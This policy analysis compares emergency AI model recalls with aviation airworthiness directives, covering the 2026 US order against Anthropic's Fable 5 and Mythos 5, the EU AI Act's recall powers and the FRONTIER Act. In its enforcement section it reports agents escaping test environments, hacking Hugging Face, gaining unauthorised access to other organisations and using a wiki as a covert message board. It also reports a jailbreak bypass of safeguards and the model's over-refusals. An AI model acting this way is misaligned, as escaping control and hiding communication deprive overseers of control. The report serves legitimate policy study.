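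Shutting down a model unnecessarily also does less harm than leaving a dangerous one running, because a company can restore a hosted model in a day, while a serious attack on a bank or power grid may do permanent damage. Aviation regulators applied similar reasoning when they grounded A320s after one event with minor injuries, before anyone had established the cause.

Anthropic may bear some of the blame. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the report as isolated. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that a company that calls its product "a munition in every press release"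 will eventually find a government that believes it.

One argument against the order is that it may have done less for safety than grounding an aircraft does. Grounding an A320 with faulty software removes the danger from that aircraft, but taking Fable 5 offline left attackers with several other models that could do everything in Amazon's report. The order therefore made people safer only if the bypass also worked on harder tasks. It also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it to repair their software. Amazon's report was about Fable 5's safeguards and gave little reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected partners. The earlier dispute about who those partners were may better explain why the order included Mythos 5.

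Anthropic objected to the standard used for the recall. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones, because every model has such jailbreaks. CNAS agrees that all models are vulnerable in principle, and says the government should judge how dangerous each jailbreak is. Anthropic did not object to government intervention as such. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of advanced models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In its 12 June statement, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

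The order also raised doubts about the government's motives. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks export controls on AI models may sometimes be warranted, questioned whether national security was the real reason. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. That would be a serious problem, because aviation-style regulation depends on companies to report their own faults.

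On the public evidence, a request to pause Fable 5 for a few days while CAISI tested the bypass would have been easy to defend. The worldwide ban on both models is harder to defend, because it came about a day after Amazon's warning and no published test shows that the bypass gave attackers anything they did not already have. The government may have had better evidence that it has not released.

### The new classifier and the terms of return

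As a technical fix, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognize and block the behavior described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

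The 99% figure measures how well the classifier handles one known technique, not variations on it or new techniques. Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If officials had demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, they accepted much less. On the day the controls ended, it was still unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

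Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. It promised to refine the classifier over the following weeks. Fable 5 was already known for refusing too much, and on launch day security workers had joked online that it would not do basic defensive tasks. After the model returned, a lawyer writing in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* found it "even touchier than before". He had earlier seen it refuse bland questions about patents because the patents covered pharmaceutical products. This is one person's impression, and refusals about medicines probably have little to do with a classifier for hacking.

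The interruption was a bigger problem for businesses than the refusals. Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that customers, particularly in Europe, had learned not to rely on American models for anything essential without a fallback. More American companies were also talking about open-source models, which no government can switch off remotely, and the most capable of these came from China.

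Anthropic also had to make three commitments, which Lutnick listed in his letter of 30 June and which AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* quotes. The company would look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own, more specific version, Anthropic says it will give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

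### Compared with an airworthiness directive

The June order was about as fast as an emergency airworthiness directive, but otherwise it had little in common with one.

| Step | A320 directives, November 2025 | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding | A malfunction that could exceed the aircraft's structural limits | A risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no fault described |
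| Public reasons | Published by the regulators | Posts and briefings by officials; the letter became public through Bloomberg |
| Same rule for similar products | Every affected aircraft with the L104 software | Two models from one company |
| Corrective action | Install L103+ or replace the computer | None specified; Anthropic and officials negotiated it |
| Conditions for return | Complete the specified work | None stated in advance |

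Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick to fill most of these gaps. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, contains 12 questions. The members asked about the factual basis for the order, who had done the technical evaluations, and whether other models had the same abilities. They also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, what would restore public access, and who would decide. An airline can usually find the answers to such questions in the directive it receives.

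Urgency does not explain the difference, because even an emergency directive from the FAA identifies the unsafe condition and states the required work. The House members asked whether Lutnick had bypassed the consultation with other agencies and the public that the law requires for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that a letter of this kind did not need one.

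Singling out Anthropic might be defensible, because an unsafe condition can be confined to one aircraft type, and officials told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. They said any model at that level would have to go through the government too. The government's treatment of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, doesn't fit this rule very well. OpenAI delayed its full launch at the government's request, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, and at first offered it to only about 20 approved organisations. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged its strongest version to be "still short of Mythos". Without a published threshold, no developer could work out in advance whether its model would need approval.

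The commitments that ended the order also covered much more than the fault. An airline that has replaced L104 has no further obligations under that directive, whereas Anthropic had to agree to cooperate on models it had not yet built. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The FAA can also issue a new directive, but only after finding an unsafe condition.

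On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government their models up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company take part. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not.

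## The European Union's power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled

Under the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled across the Union. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026 and had not publicly used it by early December. The Act covers AI models directly, whereas the US Commerce Department had to rely on an export law to act on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

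The Commission acts through its AI Office and decides for all 27 member states. That avoids the kind of disagreement that left DeepSeek banned in Italy but available in Germany.

The Act imposes extra duties on companies whose models pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Under Article 55, these companies must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

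### From an information request to a recall

The European Commission would normally start by asking the provider, the company that puts a model on the market, for information. According to the Commission's *Article 91* page, it can request the technical documents the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.

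The AI Office can also test the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so to check compliance if the provider's information is insufficient. It may also test the model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, and in that case it doesn't have to request information first.

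*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how these evaluations work. The European Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to turn off logging so that the provider can't see which tests the evaluators run. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their business ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

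At each stage the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If, during a dialogue about possible measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and take no further action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behavior, without the Commission finding that it broke the law. As in aviation, the company that made the product would propose the fix and the regulator would decide whether to accept it.

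If there is no such agreement, the Commission can request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's supply, withdrawing it or recalling it.

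### What makes a request binding

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a measure it has requested. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to its model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

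An Article 93 request is therefore an order in practice, but the Commission relies on the provider to comply because it can't carry out the measure itself. An American airline that ignores a directive faces a cost that rises with every flight. The EU's procedural rules mention periodic penalty payments, which could have a similar effect, but don't set a rate for them. A provider can challenge a measure in the EU's courts, but would normally have to comply in the meantime unless the judges suspended it.

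### The threshold for a recall

The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" applies only to measures that reduce a risk. For restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93 sets only its general opening test, that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission must evaluate a model before requesting a better safeguard, but can have the model removed from the market without evaluating it first.

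A court would probably not accept such a low threshold. EU law's general principle of proportionality prevents the Commission from using a severe measure if a milder one would work. The Commission would have to explain why a better safeguard was not enough, and would probably need at least as much evidence as it needs to request one. Cornelißen reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that it could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". But the phrase "extreme cases" does not appear in Article 93.

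The literal reading would be useful in an emergency, because the Commission could act before it had finished testing. In theory, it would also allow a recall over missing paperwork, though proportionality should rule that out in nearly all cases.

A second problem is that the Commission's power to demand compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. The Commission could fine a provider that neglected those duties, but to make the provider improve the model, it would have to evaluate the model first or move straight to a restriction, withdrawal or recall.

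### Do the definitions cover models?

The Act distinguishes between a model, such as GPT-4o, and an AI system, the finished product that people use, such as ChatGPT. *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines recall and withdrawal only for systems. Recalling a system means having it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled after it has reached "deployers". Withdrawing one means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market.

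The AI Act does not define recalling or withdrawing a model. It does define "making available on the market" for models, as supplying them for distribution or use in the EU, whether for payment or free of charge. For a hosted model, the power to restrict that supply is probably enough, because the provider supplies the model again each time someone uses it.

The gap matters more if customers have their own copies, for example when they run the model on their own servers under a licence. The Commission could borrow the definition of recall for AI systems and ask the provider to have those copies disabled, but the provider might reply that it had finished supplying them. The definition would also fit poorly because it covers systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal purposes. A court would probably give "recall" some meaning of its own, since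 Article 93 lists it separately from withdrawal, but no court has yet had to do so. If the weights are public, the provider could not disable every copy under any definition.

### The separate route for high-risk systems

The Act also regulates AI systems for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness or controlling a safety function in a machine. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, without waiting for an order, and inform its customers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the national authorities. Article 72, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, requires providers to monitor how their systems perform for as long as the systems are in use.

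Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority that has good reason to think an AI system is dangerous must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody objects, the other countries must act against the system too. If somebody does, the Commission has six months to decide. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand measures against a high-risk system that follows the rules but is still dangerous. This is closer to the "unsafe condition" of aviation law, which doesn't depend on a breach either.

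Most of this route can't be used yet, because a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main high-risk requirements, including Article 20. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, these requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain other EU laws. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The amendments did not delay the Commission's powers over models.

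Both routes can apply to the same product. Suppose a faulty language model made a hiring tool discriminate against women. A national authority could have the tool withdrawn, but only the Commission could act against the model, which might be in hundreds of other tools. While the Omnibus was still under negotiation, Christoph described a provision that would give the AI Office sole authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. That would put ChatGPT and the models behind it under the same regulator.

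### Enforcement since August 2026

The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and has said that these would continue after August and might intensify. It would use its formal powers if the dialogues did not resolve its concerns.

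The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside testers, whether they follow the testers' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. It did not send the security questions to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some of them.

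By then it also had accidents to investigate. Over the summer an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier then told the companies to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of a recall. He would not say when OpenAI had reported the wiki incident. Cornelißen notes that the company's leaders had reportedly known about it for weeks, although Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

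OpenAI and Anthropic had given the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to Euronews (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The news agency dpa-AFX had reported on 9 October that the Commission was demanding information from the two companies (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

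Lawyers doubt that the Act covers what happens during testing, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. This is a serious objection where accidents during testing are concerned, and it might stop the Commission from treating such an accident as proof that the provider had broken the rules. But the exclusion would not protect a model that people in the EU are already using.

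In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

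On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open formal investigations that month. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since at least September, which may give the Commission technical evidence without a formal evaluation.

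### How the route would handle a fault found today

If a researcher showed that a popular hosted model would, despite its safeguards, explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, the provider might not have to report it. This is because a "serious incident" under the Act must have led to actual harm, such as a death, damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to report a defect even if nobody has been hurt.

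If the AI Office heard about the fault anyway, it would probably contact the provider informally. A cooperative provider could add a classifier or disable the model within days, and the Commission might never need its formal powers. If the provider disputed the danger, the time needed would depend on which steps the Commission took.

| Step | Time limit | Can the Commission skip it? |
|---|---|---|
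| Information request | The Commission sets the deadline | Yes, if it already has the evidence |
| Structured dialogue | None | Yes |
| Evaluation | The Commission sets the deadline for access; none for the testing | Yes for a recall, on a literal reading; no for a request to reduce the risk |
| Hearing the provider before a measure | At least ten working days | Yes, if the matter is urgent |
| Fine for refusing | At least 21 days for the provider to answer preliminary findings | No |

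In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the Commission demanded information by 9 October and was still assessing the replies 58 days later, which gives some idea of the normal pace. An evaluation and a hearing would add to that, so the full process would probably take several months even if the provider answered promptly. A contested fine could take much longer. The Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and did not fine the company until December 2025.

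Under the procedural rules, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs to find only that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act (a prima facie infringement). Such an order could be ready in days, which would make it the EU's nearest equivalent to an emergency airworthiness directive.

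The shortcut may not survive a legal challenge, however. The Act's provisions on enforcement against model providers don't mention interim measures. The Commission created the power to take them in rules that the Act let it write on the details of evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that a power to remove products from the market goes beyond those details. The Commission could avoid that argument by requesting a withdrawal directly under Article 93, but it would then have to defend the literal reading of the threshold.

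It would also have to show that the fault involved a systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. Helping someone with a pathogen would meet that definition if only the best models could give that help. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would qualify only if it unlocked abilities that weaker models lack.

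GPT-4o's flattery would be a harder case, because much weaker models can flatter people too. Timing would be another obstacle, since providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

Neither Article 93 nor the procedural rules contain a procedure for returning a withdrawn model to the market. The Commission could put conditions in its request or accept binding commitments from the provider. Otherwise the provider would have to negotiate its model's return, as Anthropic did in Washington.

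## The FRONTIER bill and other US proposals for emergency orders

On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for American AI rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that testing be mandatory for the most powerful models, and that a release be "blocked or reversed" if the model does not meet high safety standards. Two days later, the Commerce Department issued its order against two of Anthropic's models.

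Amodei previously supported only transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too unclear for detailed rules, which might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, proved very good at finding flaws in widely used software. He now thinks the best comparison is with cars, aircraft and medicines, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. If AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, he expects to want stricter rules.

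Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the essay, proposes more detailed rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The rules would address four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research, which could worsen the other three. The government could "block or deter" the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which critics soon suspected in the June order.

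His essay covers testing before release much more than removing a model that people already use. In aviation terms, the plan is closer to certifying a new aircraft design than to issuing an airworthiness directive.

### Testing without a power to block

President Trump had signed a much weaker scheme on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An abandoned draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly gives no authority to create licences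 or permits for AI models. Officials who find a danger during those 30 days can therefore warn the developer, but the order gives them no power to stop the release.

That same week, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed compulsory testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but this plan also included no power to approve or block them. OpenAI wanted a civilian centre to do the testing, whereas the White House had assigned it to the National Security Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

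The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found a further weakness in OpenAI's plan. If CAISI missed the deadline for its evaluation, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. One advantage of an evaluator without a veto is that no official could use it to punish a company. A published warning might also persuade a developer to wait, particularly if ignoring it made the company easier to sue. But the institute notes that OpenAI's blueprint covers liability for severe harms in a single principle, with no workable standard.

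The institute also points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. Anthropic's plan has the same problem, which matters more there because a failed test could keep a product off the market. The FAA, by contrast, can compare an aircraft with written design standards that took decades to develop.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further in November, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the June order, called this "regulatory capture". The term describes an industry, or its largest companies,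 gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it.

The charge has some merit. Anthropic can afford evaluators and compliance staff more easily than a new rival can, and a company that helps design the tests may favour ones its own models pass. But the thresholds Anthropic proposed in June would exempt small developers, and a power to block dangerous models would threaten Anthropic before almost any other company. The charge would be stronger if private firms paid by the developers did the testing, an option Amodei's June essay leaves open.

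### The bill and its progress

In June Anthropic wrote that the power it wanted went beyond any existing proposal in Congress. That changed six weeks later, on 23 July, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill grew out of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

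The bill has three sponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes one of them, Erin Houchin, on an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment, evidently the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face. Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, then sought new language on containing models and a September committee session to amend the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

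The House referred the FRONTIER bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 other AI bills got through committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the FRONTIER bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

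### What the Secretary would have to find

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers a company's development and internal use of a model as well as its deployment. It could therefore apply to a model that escapes during testing, whereas the EU's AI Act may not.

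A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

- it gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
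- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Like an airworthiness directive, an emergency order does not require that anyone has already been hurt. But the potential harm must be far greater than in aviation, where the FAA can issue a directive for an aircraft that seats only four people.

The word "imminent" may be a weaker requirement than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the adjective describes the risk and not the disaster. Suppose a model could help someone make a pathogen, but there is no sign that anyone is trying. The risk is arguably already present, even if an attack is years away or never comes. A court might still require some evidence that the disaster was close, since "imminent" normally means about to happen.

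It is also unclear whether it would help a developer to show that rival models do the same thing, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. The definition excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could point to a textbook but not to another company's chatbot. However, the clause on weapons refers simply to help that is "not publicly available", and the developer could argue that a rival chatbot is public.

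The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons. He would need a technical assessment only if he had published methods for judging such risks, and the assessment would have to apply those methods. A Secretary who wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish any. He would have to consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. Section 8 would not require him to act, however serious the danger.

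### Partial orders and corrective action

An emergency order could restrict a model without taking it offline. The Secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, for example by closing the model to new customers or forbidding its use in virology. He could also forbid a company to offer the model without a certain safeguard, such as a classifier. Such an order would work much like the A320 directive, because the company could resume service once the safeguard was in place, without waiting for a new decision.

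Each order must identify the developer and the model, describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity", set a timeline for compliance and state what would end the order. If the developer could make a change that removes the danger, the order must describe it. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic did almost none of this. The Secretary could still issue an order when nobody knew of a fix, as EASA can when it grounds an aircraft type. An order would normally also cover modified copies of the model, which matters most when the weights are public.

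The Commerce Department might find it difficult to describe the corrective action, because Section 8 has no step in which the developer proposes a fix, as the manufacturer does in aviation. The department could ask for a proposal during the notice period, but an official in a hurry might just write "prevent this jailbreak", which would tell the developer little.

### From a provisional order to a final one

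The Secretary must begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. He must normally give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If he thinks there is no time, he can skip this step but must explain why in writing and promptly offer a chance to fix the problem afterwards. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so it would not rule out the 90 minutes' notice that Anthropic says it had in June.

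The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order lapses 45 days after it reaches the developer or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
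| 3 | Deadline for sending the order and its basis to four congressional committees |
| 10 | The developer requests a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary decides after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, and the Secretary issues a final order |
| 135 | The final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

The seven-day rule makes no difference here, because seven days after the decision would be day 47. A developer that requested a hearing on the first day would get a decision by day 30. The provisional order would then lapse by day 37, and a final order would run to day 127 at the latest. If the developer did not request a hearing, the Secretary could issue a final order as soon as the ten days had passed.

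Missing the deadline for the hearing decision would hurt the government more than the developer. Without a decision, the Secretary could not issue a final order, the provisional order would lapse on day 45, and he could not issue another on essentially the same facts. This gives officials a strong reason to decide on time, but it also means that a dangerous model could return because of a delay in the department.

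At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information he relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that term. An officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct the hearing, so the department that issued the order could also judge it. Seeing the evidence may therefore help the developer more than the hearing itself. Anthropic says that in June nobody told the company what the threat was.

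The Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but would need a new finding each time. An airworthiness directive stays in force until the regulator replaces or cancels it. An expiry date makes more sense for AI, because the case against a model may depend on a prediction about attackers or a comparison with rival models, and either can be out of date within months.

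### Ending an order and telling the public

The Secretary must rescind an order, wholly or partly, once the developer meets the criteria stated in the order or the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer applies for rescission, the Secretary has 14 days to answer. A company that installed a good fix in one day could wait two weeks for permission to resume, unless the original order already allowed it to resume once that fix was installed.

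He must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind, but may redact trade secrets, security details and information that would endanger the public. Some redaction is necessary because a full description of a jailbreak would help people use it. He does not have to publish provisional orders. If one lapsed after 45 days, Congress would receive an explanation but the public might not. Customers would have lost a product for that time without learning why, and other developers could not check their own models for the same fault. The bill would be better if it required at least a short public summary on the first day.

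### Court review and the ban on other routes

A developer could not ask a court to suspend a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless it claimed that Section 8 or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. The wait could last up to 45 days. If the provisional order lapsed and no final order followed, no court would decide whether the Secretary had used the power correctly.

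The delay is meant to stop a judge from suspending an order on the first day, which might let a catastrophe happen before anyone had examined the evidence. But 45 days is a long time for a company whose main product is offline, and the ban on Fable 5 would have ended long before a court could consider it. Congress could have allowed a judge to check within a week or so that the Secretary had some evidence, and left the full review for later.

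The federal district court in Washington, D.C. would hear challenges to final orders and have to set a schedule within ten days. It could overturn an order that was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this standard usually ask whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision, rather than deciding the technical question themselves. The order would normally stay in force during the case.

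Section 8 would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ignore such a restriction and go to court. This is probably the bill's most direct response to the problem that the Fable 5 order exposed, whether or not the sponsors had that order in mind.

The ban might be easy to avoid, however, because it applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. Lutnick's letter mentioned foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could give a similar reason and use export law again. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive. Public statements such as those Sacks made about Fable 5 could help prove this.

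### A fine of $10 million a day

Anyone bound by an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. That is a small sum for the largest developers. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune, or about $185 million a day. The maximum daily penalty for one continuing violation would be about 5% of its daily revenue.

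If Anthropic defied an order for all 135 days, it would owe $1.35 billion and take in about $25 billion in revenue. Much of that revenue would come from other models, so the fine is better compared with sales of the suspended one. If that model brought in more than about a twentieth of the company's revenue, its daily revenue before costs would exceed the daily fine. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, an amount the American penalty would take 204 days to reach.

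The Attorney General could also ask the court for an injunction, which the judge would have to grant if the company had violated the order or was about to. People who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An executive might pay $10 million a day out of company funds to keep a profitable model online, but would be much less likely to risk prison. The low fine is therefore a smaller weakness than it looks, though fines tied to revenue, as Anthropic proposed, would rise as the industry grew.

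### Models below the threshold

Section 8 of the FRONTIER bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The bill would require the Under Secretary to choose the threshold that best captures the models presenting catastrophic risk and to take account of more efficient training methods. Better efficiency lets developers build a dangerous model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary could only raise it.

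Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He wrote that some of these had advanced the frontier, meaning they were more capable than any earlier model, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Unless the bill's way of counting operations gives a much higher figure than his, the Secretary could not have used Section 8 against those models, whatever they could do.

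The gap would widen as training became more efficient. If the computation needed for the same abilities halved each year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years by one trained at the threshold, and after that by models below it.

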